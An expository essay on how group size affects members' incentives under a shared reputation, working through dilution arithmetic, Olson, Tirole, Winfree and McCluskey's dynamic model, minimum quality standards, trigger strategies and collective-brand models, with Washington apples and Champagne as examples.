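# Group size and individual incentives under a shared reputation

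## What a shared reputation is and why the size of the group might matter

A collective reputation is what outsiders expect of any member of a group, based on the group's past conduct. Food regions, professions and large firms all have one. A shopper who picks up an apple with a "Washington" sticker has usually never heard of the orchard, so she judges the apple by the Washington apples she has eaten before. Economists study such reputations because of the incentives they create. A grower who takes care over the fruit bears the full cost of doing so, but every grower in the state benefits from the better reputation. As more growers share the name, the grower who took the care receives a smaller part of the benefit. This fall in a member's own return from good conduct is called dilution, and the usual conclusion is that a shared reputation gives members of a large group little incentive to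 behave well.

*Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) uses the Washington apple industry to illustrate the problem. An apple is an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality only by using it. Buyers can see colour, shape and size in the shop, and the industry's grading system rewarded growers for those three while mostly ignoring taste and texture. The state sticker showed only where the fruit came from. Some large packing houses, such as Stemilt Growers, added their own stickers, which gave their fruit traceability: outsiders could tell which member of the group had supplied it. Smaller producers who added no mark could cut costs, sell a poorer apple and still get the price that Washington's reputation brought. This is free riding, which means benefiting from a reputation that others maintain without helping to maintain it.

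Growers face the same temptation with old fruit. Apples that spend more than nine months in storage can lose acid and crispness, and the industry lobbied the state legislature for a law that generally barred growers from selling the previous year's crop as fresh after 1 October. They could still sell it to juicers and canners at a much lower price. Evans Fruit Company, a packing house in Yakima, sued, arguing that the law was unconstitutional, and a county judge granted its request in September 2002. The industry evidently thought the temptation common enough to need a law, though one lawsuit cannot show how many growers wanted to sell old apples as fresh.

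### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose good conduct costs each grower in a region 20 a year, and that if every grower behaves well, higher prices bring each of them an extra 100 a year. Suppose also that the region's reputation rises in proportion to the share of growers who behave well, so that if half of them do, every grower receives an extra 50, including those who behave badly. In a region of N growers, one who switches from bad conduct to good raises that share by 1/N and their own income by 100/N. The switch pays if 100/N is more than 20.

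| Growers (N) | Own gain from behaving well | Gain minus cost | What each ends up with if all decide alone | What each would have if all behaved well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 25 | +5 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | undetermined | 80 |
| 6 | 16.67 | −3.33 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 1 | −19 | 0 | 80 |

With four growers, each earns more by behaving well, but with six, each earns more by behaving badly. This is true whatever the other growers do, because each additional well-behaved grower raises the average by the same amount. All six growers therefore behave badly and earn nothing, although each would have earned 80 if all had behaved well. Starting with all six behaving well does not prevent this, because the first grower to stop increases its income from 80 to 83.33, while each of the other five loses 16.67.

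The group's interest in good conduct does not weaken as the group grows. Taking care costs one grower 20 and brings 100/N to each of the N growers, for a total of 100 whatever the size of N. But the careful grower's own share of that 100 shrinks as N grows. In a region of 100 growers, the careful grower pays 20 and receives 1, while the other growers receive 99 between them.

### Olson on large groups, Tirole on reputation

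The general argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) discusses trade unions, lobbies and cartels rather than reputation specifically. It concerns collective goods, which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has them. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group would not act on their common interest unless somebody coerced them or offered them a separate reward for contributing, although many social scientists of the time assumed that they would. He concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." He quotes an earlier version of this observation from David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they shared but a thousand people could not.

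Olson also gave a rule for when a member will provide a collective good alone. The member gains by paying the entire cost if F is greater than C/V, where F is the fraction of the group's gain that goes to this member, C is the total cost of the good and V is its value to the whole group. In the apple example, the good is the improvement in the region's name from one grower's care. It is worth 100 to the group and costs 20, so C/V is one fifth. With N equal growers, F is 1/N, which exceeds one fifth only if there are fewer than five growers. Olson's later dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) describes the same dilution without algebra. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million.

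Economists had already modelled the reputations of single firms, but Jean Tirole knew of no formal work on collective reputation when he took up the subject in the early 1990s. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) models a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' individual reputations, which outsiders see only imperfectly. This imperfection is essential because outsiders who saw every member's record perfectly would have no use for the group's reputation. But outsiders must see something of individual conduct. Tirole wrote in the 1993 working paper behind the article that members would otherwise have no incentive to sustain the group's good name.

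Tirole mainly wanted to explain why bad reputations last. In his model, an outsider offers a member either a valuable task or a lesser one, depending on how likely the member seems to cheat. A single burst of cheating can become permanent. Those who took part have bad records and therefore less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have clean records, but outsiders cannot tell them from old cheats whose records look clean, so they distrust both. If that distrust lasts long enough, a newcomer does better by cheating at once than by waiting for it to end, and the next generation then faces the same distrust.

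Tirole did not consider the number of members in the group, as Winfree and McCluskey pointed out. They built a model in which quality falls as that number rises.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 100/N calculation holds only under certain conditions:

- Outsiders see only the group's average conduct.
- Members decide separately, and one member's choice does not alter another's.
- Nobody inside the group monitors or punishes.
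- Reputation responds in proportion to the average.

Evidence on real groups tests these assumptions as much as the conclusion. If a large group behaves well, the arithmetic may still be right, but one of the assumptions may not hold for that group. Small departures from the assumptions can matter a great deal.

A grower's incentive also depends on whether outsiders can tell the growers apart. If one buyer in four can, and pays each grower according to that grower's own record, good conduct in a region of a hundred growers earns a grower 25 from those buyers and 0.75 from the rest, which is more than the cost of 20. With these numbers, good conduct pays in a group of any size once a fifth of the buyers can trace the fruit to its grower.

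Discipline within the group can have a similar effect. Suppose a growers' association inspects one member in five each year, chosen at random, and fines every cheat it finds 100. The expected fine for cheating is 20, and a grower always gains less than that by cheating, so none is tempted, however many growers there are. Tirole analyzed a version of this for a firm, which he treated as a workers' cooperative with a large, constant workforce and customers who see only the average quality of past output. One worker's carelessness barely affects demand. Workers still take care if the effort is less of a burden than the expected loss of pay from being caught and dismissed, and that condition doesn't depend on the number of workers. The same firm can also get stuck with a poor reputation, which keeps pay low and so gives workers little reason to fear dismissal.

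The size problem may affect inspection itself. Tirole took the firm's chance of catching a careless worker as given, but members of a large group may well be harder to watch. Inspection is also a collective good, because every member benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Olson expected the costs of organising to rise with the number of members. But he noted that an already organised group can publicise who has contributed and who has not, so the visibility of a member's conduct depends partly on the group's own arrangements.

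It is easy to overlook the assumption that members decide separately. In *The Free Rider Problem*, the philosopher Garrett Cullity includes a version of it among the conditions that give people a reason to free ride, namely that one member's choice has little effect on how much the others contribute. If a grower in a region of six could count on one neighbour to follow their example, good conduct would bring in 33.33 instead of 16.67, which would make it profitable. Olson considered the objection that a rational member will contribute because others would stop if he stopped. He answered that in a large group nobody notices one defection, so nobody reacts to it. For groups of middling size, where members do notice, he thought the outcome was indeterminate. Decisions can also be linked without members reacting to each other, when a single choice fixes the conduct of many members at once. Copies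 of one trained AI model may be a case of this.

Proportional response is the least realistic of the four conditions, at least for buyers who either trust a name or avoid it. Suppose ten growers share a name and buyers pay the premium only if all ten behave well. A grower who behaves badly loses the whole 100 to save 20, so good conduct pays as long as the other nine keep it up. If the other nine are already behaving badly, good conduct earns nothing. If buyers instead tolerate one bad grower in ten, each grower would like to be that one. A threshold can therefore make incentives in a group of ten much stronger than 100/N, or remove them altogether, depending on where the threshold is set and what members expect of each other.

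These arguments also assume that members care only about their own income. Olson granted that altruists might act for the group but thought the exception had little practical importance. He pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on. This is good evidence about large sums over long periods, but it is less relevant where good conduct requires little sacrifice or is a matter of professional pride.

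### Three meanings of size

Studies of group reputation use the word "size" for different quantities. The argument directly concerns only the number of members who decide separately how to behave, which is the N in 100/N. From here on, "group size" means that number.

A group's total output is different from its number of members. One company that owns every orchard in a region may sell an enormous quantity of fruit, but its incentive is not diluted, because it bears the full cost of its conduct and receives the full benefit. If ten thousand smallholders owned the same land, output might be the same, but each one's incentive would almost disappear. In practice, membership and output often grow together. Winfree and McCluskey let every firm in their model sell exactly one unit, so adding a firm also adds output. A field study that compares small regions with large ones faces the same difficulty,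 and it matters more there because extra output can lower the price even if quality has not changed. Larger groups may also have more resources and more people who might contribute them, which is why the sociologist Pamela Oliver disputed the claim that large groups fail.

Market share matters because members are rarely equal. (The term can also mean the whole group's share of a wider market, which doesn't measure how many people are deciding.) In Olson's example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate, the size of the group is the assessed value of all their property, not the number of owners, and an owner of vast estates has far more reason to lobby than the owner of a cottage. Similarly, suppose one grower sells 30 per cent of a region's apples and fifty small growers sell the rest in equal shares. With the values used above, the premium for a perfect reputation is five times the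 cost of care on each apple. The large grower's care raises the average by 0.3, and so raises the price of each of their own apples by one and a half times what the care costs. The large grower therefore profits from taking care, although 51 growers share the name and, going by 100/N, nobody would bother. A small grower, with 1.4 per cent of the fruit, would get back only seven hundredths of the cost, and so doesn't take care. The small growers still benefit from the higher price that the large grower's care supports, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

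## The model in which a larger group produces lower quality

In the 100/N calculation, a group's reputation adjusts at once. In practice, a good reputation takes time to earn, and a producer who lowers quality can keep charging the old price until buyers notice. Winfree and McCluskey built this delay into their model. They treated reputation as a natural resource that several firms share, as fishing boats share a stock of fish. A firm depletes the shared reputation when it sells poor goods at a price based on past quality, and adds to it when its goods are better than buyers expect.

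### The set-up

N identical firms share a name, and no firm enters or leaves. Each sells one unit per period. The product is an experience good without traceability, so every firm receives the same price p(R), which rises with the group's reputation R. Each firm chooses its own quality q and pays a cost c(q), which climbs more steeply the higher the quality. Reputation moves towards the group's average quality:

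dR/dt = s × (average quality − R)

Here s is the speed of consumer learning. If time is measured in years and s is 1, buyers' expectations close about 63 per cent of any gap within a year. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, and each tries to maximise the discounted total of p(R) − c(q).

The price doesn't depend on how much the group sells, so extra firms don't push it down. If quality falls as N grows, the cause must be weaker incentives.

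### What reputation is worth to one firm

A firm that is thinking of improving its quality needs to know what a better group reputation would be worth to it. Economists call this value a shadow price. It is the amount by which the firm's discounted future profit would rise if R were one unit higher today, and λ stands for it here. One more unit of quality from one firm raises the group's average by 1/N, so reputation starts to rise at a rate of s/N. The firm therefore improves its quality up to the point where

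c'(q) = λs/N

The left side is the cost of a little more quality, and the right side is the firm's diluted return.

λ depends on how long an improvement in reputation lasts. While it lasts, the firm's price is higher by p'(R). If the other firms keep their quality unchanged, the improvement wears off at rate s, and λ equals p'/(r + s). If they respond to the better reputation by raising their own quality, the improvement wears off more slowly and λ is larger. λ therefore depends on the rule φ(R), which gives the other firms' quality at each level of reputation, and in particular on its slope φ'(R).

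Winfree and McCluskey set this slope at 1. The shadow price is then p'/(r + s/N), and in the steady state, where quality and reputation have both stopped changing,

p'(R) = (1 + rN/s) c'(q)

For a single firm the bracket is 1 + r/s. It grows with N, so the last bit of quality must cost less relative to what it adds to the price. Quality is therefore lower in a larger group, which is the article's main result.

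### Do rivals respond one for one?

Winfree and McCluskey derive the slope of 1 from the steady state, where all the firms are alike and reputation has caught up with quality, so φ(R) = R. They differentiate both sides to get φ'(R) = 1. But this step is valid only if the equation holds over a range of values, and it holds only at the steady state. Two lines can cross at a point and have quite different slopes there. There seems to be no published correction or comment on this step, so the objection is algebra that readers can check for themselves, not an established finding.

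The article's stability analysis supports the same conclusion. Winfree and McCluskey show that the steady state is a saddle point, so one path leads quality and reputation back to it after a disturbance. If reputation is above its steady-state level, it can fall back only if quality is lower than reputation. Along that path, quality must therefore rise by less than one unit for each one-unit rise in reputation.

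If the other firms hold their quality fixed, the slope is 0 and the condition becomes

p'(R) = N(1 + r/s) c'(q)

Winfree and McCluskey derive the same condition later in the article, for a lone firm that cheats while the rest keep to an agreed quality. It was also their main condition in the 2003 conference version, where s is 1. They added the weaker form of dilution in the journal article.

Both conditions are special cases of a general condition in which the coefficient on c'(q) is N(1 + r/s) − (N − 1)φ'. Each additional firm adds 1 + r/s − φ' to that coefficient. This amount is positive for any φ' up to 1, so quality falls as the group grows. With r at 5 per cent and s at 1, each new firm adds 1.05 if rivals do not respond (φ' = 0) but only 0.05 if they respond one for one (φ' = 1).

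The two versions also differ in how patience changes the effect of group size. With a slope of 1, the effect disappears as the discount rate approaches zero, so very patient firms would supply nearly the same quality in a group of a thousand as alone. With fixed rivals, the factor N remains however patient the firms are, as in the 100/N calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose p'(R) = 10 − R and c'(q) = q, so the price is 10R − R²/2 and the cost is q²/2, and r is still 0.05 and s is still 1. The units are arbitrary.

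| Firms (N) | Quality if rivals hold still | Yearly profit per firm | Quality if rivals respond one for one | Yearly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88 | 25.0 | 4.88 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 7.9 | 4.00 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1.43 | 12.2 |

With ten firms, free riding costs each firm 4 per cent of its profit in one version of the model and 68 per cent in the pessimistic one. A trade association might reasonably ignore the smaller loss, but the larger one would destroy most of the value of the name. Intermediate slopes give results closer to the pessimistic version. For example, if rivals respond by half a unit for each unit of reputation, quality with ten firms is 1.43.

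Finding the right slope means solving the game for a rule that is each firm's best choice when all the others follow it. If the rule is a straight line, the slope for ten firms is about −0.05. Firms ease off very slightly when reputation improves, and quality settles at 0.84, just below the figure for fixed rivals. With a hundred firms, quality is again 0.09. Fershtman and Nitzan found a similar effect for public goods in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991). Free riding got worse when people could adjust their contributions to the total already built up, because each could then rely on others' future contributions as well as their current ones.

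Nonlinear rules can do much better, though. In *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, Dockner and Nishimura describe a project with many equilibria, one of which can reach the efficient level in the long run without a central planner. At that level, members contribute more when the accumulated stock is larger, so one member's contribution encourages the others. In *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) found a very large set of equilibria in a game about climate pollution. The equilibrium economists usually study, in which behaviour changes smoothly with the stock, was the worst of the set for the players.

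A slope of 1 is therefore possible, but it is an extreme case. If the slope were above 1, any small rise in reputation would cause a larger rise in quality, and reputation would keep moving away from its resting point. For smooth rules, then, Winfree and McCluskey's formula gives the highest quality a group could sustain, but their article does not show that a group would reach it.

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *The Free Rider Problem: a Dynamic Analysis*, also found a range of steady states for a durable public good. When members could withdraw what they had put in, the top of the range rose with the number of members and the bottom fell. The rise at the top need not carry over to a shared reputation, because contributions to a public good add up, while reputation follows the average and doesn't change when a new member supplies average quality. This section's model also gives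 firms no benefit from sharing a name, unlike models such as that of Nocke and Strausz, in *Collective Brand Reputation*, where pooling gives buyers better information about a producer active in several markets.

### Minimum quality standards

Winfree and McCluskey's first proposed remedy is an enforced minimum quality standard that every firm must meet to use the name. The group sets the minimum at the quality a single owner would choose, which is 4.88 in the example. Every firm would prefer to go lower, so each supplies exactly 4.88 and earns 25.0, more than it would without the standard. Winfree and McCluskey compare this to a cartel whose members agree to hold output down to the level a monopolist would choose.

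The value of the standard depends on the disputed slope. With ten firms, the standard adds about 17 to each firm's yearly profit if rivals do not respond, but only about 1 if they respond one for one. Inspection that cost each firm 2 a year would be well worth the money in the first case but would cost more than it gained in the second.

The economist Nancy Bockstael had concluded in 1984 that such standards could raise neither social welfare nor producers' returns, and thought that they might serve as a politically acceptable way to restrict supply. In her analysis, buyers know the quality of each item before they pay, so a careless producer already receives a lower price. Winfree and McCluskey reach the opposite conclusion because the buyers in their model cannot judge quality before they pay. Whether a standard helps therefore depends on what buyers know, and a group whose members are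 easy to trace has less need for a standard.

The argument leaves out some practical matters. Buyers in the model cannot trace quality to a firm, but whoever enforces the minimum standard has to, and must do so before the goods leave the producer. The firms in the model are also identical. If some growers had poor land, a standard that suited the rest might cost them more than they earned from the better reputation, and they would have good reason to vote against it. Winfree and McCluskey demonstrate a gain to firms but do not work out what buyers gain or lose.

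Winfree and McCluskey (2020) later made the remedy more conditional. In *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms*, sellers have their own reputations and also share the platform's. The best standard then depends on how many sellers comply and how the platform charges them. A fee based on the seller's price weakens the incentive to supply good quality, while a fixed fee or one based on quantity does not (though it increases market power). Compliance with real standards is also imperfect, and studies of wine regions give some idea of their effects.

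### Trigger strategies and quality wars

Where a standard is not politically feasible, Winfree and McCluskey suggest that the firms could discipline each other through trigger strategies. Every firm starts at the quality a single owner would choose. If the group's reputation falls below the level this quality supports, the other firms conclude that somebody has cheated and lower their own quality for a set period. All firms then return to the original quality. The threat works if a firm would earn less over the cheating, punishment and recovery periods together than it would by never cheating.

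In the ten-firm example, suppose one firm cuts its quality from 4.88 to 0.53, its most profitable long-run choice if nobody reacts. Its profit would eventually settle at 34.4 a year instead of 25.0, and the profit of each of the other nine would drop to 22.7. Now suppose the others notice after a year, and all ten firms then supply a quality of 0.87 for a year. Ignoring discounting, the cheat gains about 10.9 in the first year and loses about 13.7 through the punishment, so cheating is unprofitable. If the others take two years to notice, the cheat gains about 21 and loses about 14, so the firms would need a longer punishment to deter cheating.

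Most of the damage from a quality war comes after it ends. During the war year each firm earns 26.5, more than it would from cooperating, because it saves on quality at once while buyers still pay for the old reputation. By the end of that year reputation has fallen to 2.24, less than half its original level. The firms then go back to paying the full cost of good quality, but the price recovers only as fast as buyers learn, and each firm loses about 15.2 over the following years. Winfree and McCluskey identify this delay as the main difference from a price war, after which firms can raise their prices again immediately.

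The delay also makes it harder to know whether firms would carry out the threat. The nine honest firms lose the same 13.7 as the cheat, and Winfree and McCluskey point out that a punishment is credible only if those inflicting it would still want to when the time came. Jaakkola and Wagener's best outcomes depend on similar responses. In their climate example, countries respond to one that pollutes too much by not cleaning up after it, which may even let the climate drift to a worse state that lasts.

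Group size also affects how easily the firms can detect cheating. In a group of ten, one cheat of this kind eventually lowers the common reputation by about 9 per cent. In a group of a hundred, it lowers it by 1 per cent, which the effects of a wet summer could easily hide. The firms would have to either ignore small falls, which lets cheats go unpunished, or respond to them and risk starting a ruinous quality war when the cause was bad weather. However, the incentive to cooperate may not always decline as groups grow. Wang and Zudenkova studied repeated contributions by people who are sometimes unable to contribute and must then rely on the rest. For some values of their parameters, the incentive to cooperate increased with size in small groups and decreased in large ones.

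### Washington apples as an illustration

Winfree and McCluskey apply both remedies to the Washington growers. Under a trigger strategy, the state sticker would indicate eating quality as well as origin, and growers would stop using it during a quality war. That would presumably keep some of the poor fruit from harming the shared reputation. But Winfree and McCluskey doubt this would work with so many growers, since large cartels are hard to sustain, and they suggest that minimum standards may suit large groups better.

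A standard for taste and texture was technically feasible. Packers could measure soluble solids (mostly sugar) with a near-infrared sorter and firmness with an acoustic sensor, both without damaging the apple. The Washington Apple Commission had proposed such standards for a new elite apple. Winfree and McCluskey cite Spain's "Galician Veal" label as a precedent. Producers may use the label only if they are located in the region and meet strict rules on quality and production. Spanish consumers were willing to pay a significant premium for the labeled meat.

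In an earlier study, Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro used monthly market data from July 1996 to November 1999 to estimate that Washington apples had a good but declining reputation. Winfree and McCluskey offer their model as an explanation, and it is plausible, but the apples cannot count as a test of it because the estimate came first and prompted the model. The estimate also covers only one group over about three years, whereas the model predicts how quality differs between larger and smaller groups, and neither study reports whether the number of growers changed.

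Other explanations fit the same decline. Under the industry's grading system, a single owner of every orchard would have had much the same reason to neglect taste. Red Delicious, the state's most widely grown variety, also sold for less than newer ones such as Gala and Fuji, so some buyers may have come to prefer a different apple. Separating these explanations from dilution would require comparing groups that differ in the number of producers but whose buyers can trace their purchases equally well.

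## Models in which sharing a name strengthens incentives

In Winfree and McCluskey's model, an extra member can only weaken incentives. But a small seller may struggle to earn a reputation alone. A buyer learns little about a beekeeper from one jar of honey, because careful producers sometimes make a poor jar and careless ones sometimes make a good one. If one purchase barely changes a buyer's opinion, the beekeeper gains little by taking care. When ten beekeepers share a name, buyers learn about it much faster, and a good record may be worth more to each of them. Sharing a name strengthens incentives if the effect of this extra information outweighs dilution.

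### What buyers learn from a group's record

*The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) models this trade-off over two periods. A unit of the product is worth 1 to a buyer if its quality is high and 0 if it is low. Only some firms are capable of improving their quality. Before the first period, each firm decides once whether to invest in quality. A capable firm that invests produces a high-quality unit with probability g in each period. Every other firm does so with a lower probability, b. Buyers cannot see who is capable or who has invested. In the second period, they know the quality of the first units and pay what they expect the next unit to be worth.

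Fishman and colleagues illustrate the model with g = 0.95, b = 0.4 and one capable firm in four. If a firm on its own produces a good first unit, buyers think there is a 44 per cent chance that it is capable and has invested, and they pay 0.643 for the next unit. After a poor first unit they pay 0.415, which is 0.228 less. Investing raises the chance of a good unit by 0.55, so it raises the firm's expected revenue from the next unit by 0.55 × 0.228, or about 0.125. If investing costs 0.14, the firm will not invest, even though doing so would make its product worth 0.55 more to buyers in each period.

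Now let m firms share a name. Firms can recognise each other's ability, so capable firms join with capable firms and leave the others to form groups of their own. Buyers see how many of the group's m units were good, but not who made them. If k were good and a fraction f of all groups are capable, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this group is capable:

P(k) = f g^k (1 − g)^(m−k) / [f g^k (1 − g)^(m−k) + (1 − f) b^k (1 − b)^(m−k)]

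Each member then receives a price of b + (g − b) × P(k). In a group of three, the price is 0.849 if all three units were good and 0.475 if one was poor. A single failure costs the firm responsible 0.375, compared with 0.228 when the firm is on its own. It costs the other two members just as much, but the firm ignores their losses when it decides whether to invest.

The table shows how much a capable member gains by investing. If members decide separately, the gain is what one member loses by not investing while the others do. If they decide jointly, so that one choice binds all members, the gain is what each earns if all invest minus what each earns if none does. In the paper, a joint decision corresponds to a group that can check whether members have invested and expel those who haven't.

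| Gain to each member from investing | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member decides alone | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.040 |
| One joint decision binds all | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.344 | 0.433 | 0.522 |

Fishman and colleagues report a gain from investing of 0.12 for a single firm, 0.19 for three members who decide separately, and more than 0.14 in groups of two to five. The other figures here are calculated from their equations. If investing costs 0.14, members who decide separately invest only in groups of two to five, since the gain falls to 0.110 with six members. If members decide jointly, the gain keeps rising with group size towards 0.55, the full difference that investment makes to quality, because buyers learn more from a longer record and nobody can free ride.

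Capable firms would choose a group of five, the largest in which investing is still profitable, because buyers pay more for the same success rate when the record is longer. A group of three could sustain investment at a higher cost than any other size could. But the model doesn't guarantee that any group will invest. If buyers expect no investment, they pay nothing extra for a good record, so no firm has a reason to invest. The equilibria with investment also require buyers to assume that a group of any unexpected size isn't investing. Fishman and colleagues concede that this belief is somewhat unreasonable for larger groups whose members cannot free ride, since capable firms are the ones that gain from a longer record.

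### When a firm's own record is long enough

The benefit of sharing a name depends on how little buyers know about each firm. If buyers had seen two units from a lone firm instead of one, its gain from investing would be 0.253. This equals the figure for a joint decision by two firms, because in both cases one choice determines the quality of two observed units. It is also more than firms that decide separately could gain in a group of any size in this example. A seller with a long record of its own therefore has little to gain from a shared name, and traceability would strengthen its incentives more than extra members would.

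Online hiring offers some support for this. *Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015), which presents a later version of the model, cites a study by Stanton and Thomas. They found that employers paid inexperienced workers more if they were affiliated with an outsourcing agency than if they were independent. The pay gap faded as employers learned how productive each worker was. This fits the idea that a shared name matters most to people with short records, although higher pay for agency workers does not show that they tried harder.

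The 2015 version also compares a group of independent firms with a single owner of several products. With ten products and the numbers in the table, the owner gains about 0.40 by investing in the tenth, because the price of all ten depends on it. This is ten times what an independent member would gain. Single ownership therefore removes the dilution of incentives, although it is not quite a joint decision because the owner can still neglect one product while maintaining the others.

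Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants had better hygiene than independent ones, which is consistent with a benefit from sharing a name. However, chains also inspect their outlets, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reputation from that of supervision. Within a chain, company-owned restaurants had better hygiene than franchised ones, which is consistent with free riding by franchisees.

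The best group size depends on supervision. If an outside auditor can certify each member's investment for a fixed fee, nobody can free ride, and a larger group is again better because its longer record earns a higher price. The group must reach a minimum size before the higher price covers both the investment and the audit. The upper limit on size therefore applies to groups that cannot check their members, though Fishman and colleagues expect administrative limits to restrict the size of other groups too.

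### How buyers interpret one failure

The result for separate deciders changes completely if g = 1, so that a capable firm that invests never produces a poor unit. A single failure then proves to buyers that the group isn't capable, however many good units the other members have made, and the price falls to b. The member who caused the failure suffers the full drop in price. Since a perfect record is more impressive in a larger group, the drop gets bigger as the group grows. The gain from investing is

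(1 − b)² × f / [f + (1 − f) b^m]

which rises with m instead of falling. The next table uses the model's equations to show what happens as g approaches 1, with members deciding separately and the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance that an investing firm produces a good unit | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.040 |
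| 99% | 0.155 | 0.227 | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.040 |
| 100% | 0.164 | 0.243 | 0.302 | 0.349 | 0.360 |

Dilution disappears only if careful members never fail. If they succeed 99 per cent of the time, the gain in small groups is well above what it is at 95 per cent, but in a group of ten it is almost the same. Buyers expect about six poor units from ten incapable firms, so one poor unit out of ten looks like bad luck in a capable group. Their confidence that the group is capable falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 95 per cent.

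Dilution in this model therefore depends on how outsiders interpret a single failure. When g is 0.95, the first failure in a group of ten lowers the price from 0.950 to 0.942. A second lowers it to 0.785 and a third to 0.442. A member who expects the others to do well can be careless with little effect on the price, though three careless members could ruin the group's reputation. In a group of three, a single failure causes most of the fall in price.

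Buyers in the model can reasonably judge the whole group by one member, because its members are either all capable or all incapable. If buyers thought a group might contain one bad firm among many good ones, they would learn much less about the rest from one member's failure, and that failure would not necessarily destroy the group's reputation, even with g = 1. The result for g = 1 therefore requires that members be alike in ability and never fail by accident.

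For any g below 1, the gain to separate deciders falls towards zero as the group grows, and with the numbers used here, ten members are already too many. Fishman and colleagues speculate that Champagne owes some of its success to natural boundaries that happen to enclose "just the right" number of producers, but Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, count more than 16,000 growers and 300 Champagne houses under the name. The longer record alone seems unlikely to discipline so many separate growers, so Champagne probably also depends on something the model leaves out, such as enforced rules or houses that buyers know individually.

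### Head offices and local outlets

In many organisations, one member's conduct affects every product sold under the name, while the conduct of each of the others affects only one product. Nocke and Strausz call the first a global player, such as the head office of a restaurant chain, and the others local players, such as its franchisees. In their model, a product is good only if both the global and the local player make an effort. Buyers cannot observe effort and rely on a noisy signal of the previous period's quality. After enough bad signals, they stop buying and the players stop making an effort, both permanently. As with the trigger strategies described earlier, bad luck can set off this punishment, so the best arrangement discourages shirking with the fewest accidental breakdowns.

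Nocke and Strausz illustrate one of their results with three markets. In each, the chance of a bad signal is one in three after good work and two in three after poor work, so shirking doubles that chance in a market with its own brand. Under a shared brand, buyers see only how many of the three signals were bad. The figures below follow from these probabilities.

| Who shirks | Chance that all three signals are bad | Chance that at least two are bad |
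|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 27 | 7 in 27 |
| One franchisee | 2 in 27 | 11 in 27 |
| Head office, in all three markets | 8 in 27 | 20 in 27 |

If buyers leave only after three bad signals, a head office that shirks in every market makes a breakdown eight times as likely. One franchisee who shirks only doubles the risk, just as under a separate brand. If buyers leave after two bad signals, the franchisee's shirking multiplies the risk by only 1.6, because a franchisee who works hard may still lose customers through the failures of the other two. Sharing a brand therefore makes the head office easier to discipline, but it cannot make the franchisees easier to discipline and often makes them harder to discipline.

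When only the head office's effort is costly, a shared brand is at least as good as separate ones. As the number of markets grows, the loss from accidental breakdowns disappears, provided the players are patient enough for the threat to work. When only the franchisees' effort is costly, separate brands are at least as good. When both efforts are costly, a shared brand never does better than separate ones if each player's share of the revenue matches their share of the cost. To offset the franchisees' temptation to free ride, the head office has to give them a larger share of the revenue than their share of the cost. A shared brand is then better if the players are patient enough, even if the head office bears only a small part of the cost. But at any given level of patience, there is a limit to how many markets the brand can cover.

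Even in the most favourable case, sharing a name eliminates the loss connected with the head office's effort but does not reduce the loss connected with the franchisees' effort. Suppose a good product brings in revenue of 1 and total effort costs 0.2, so each market would ideally earn 0.8 per period. With the signals above, separate brands earn at most 0.6 because bad luck sometimes ends the business. As the players become very patient and the brand very large, a shared brand's earnings per market approach a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6. The weight on 0.8 is the head office's share of the effort cost, and the weight on 0.6 is the franchisees' share. If they split the cost equally, each market earns 0.7.

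Nocke and Strausz also consider a head office that must choose the same effort in every market, as it does with national advertising. It can no longer neglect one market and rely on good signals from the others. A shared brand then performs at least as well as before, and strictly better if the players are patient enough.

Nocke and Strausz's result for franchisees seems to conflict with Fishman and colleagues' result that separate deciders in groups of two to five did better than lone firms. The two models make different assumptions about what buyers don't know. In Nocke and Strausz's model, every player can produce good quality, and each market keeps generating its own signals. In Fishman and colleagues' model, buyers doubt whether a firm is capable and have seen only one of its units, so the records of similar firms help them judge it. Separate deciders benefit from pooling their records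 in that model because they share a hidden trait. If members' abilities were unrelated, buyers would learn nothing about one member from another's success. *A Gate-and-Menu Theory of Collective Tourism Brand Value* (2026) cites Nocke and Strausz only for the free-riding side of the argument, but their analysis of the head office supports the opposite side.

### When a good reputation weakens effort

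In the models so far, a better record always gives a stronger reason to invest. But a reputation can also become so good that one more success adds almost nothing to it, which makes it tempting to stop making an effort. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) studies this temptation, using the example of a limousine company with two drivers. Only competent drivers can give a better ride by making an effort. Each customer gets one of the two drivers at random and sees how recent rides went. The company can publish the reviews with or without the drivers' names.

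An extreme case shows why leaving names off reviews might strengthen incentives. Assume that half of all drivers are competent, that a competent driver who makes an effort gives a good ride nine times in ten, and that an incompetent driver never does. Customers see the last two reviews. If reviews carry names, a driver whose latest review is good must be competent, and the next review cannot change the next customer's mind, so that driver has no immediate reason to make an effort. If two drivers share anonymous reviews, customers know after a good review only that at least one of the two is competent. The probability that today's driver is competent is 83 per cent after two good reviews but only 58 per cent after one good and one bad, so effort today still affects tomorrow's price.

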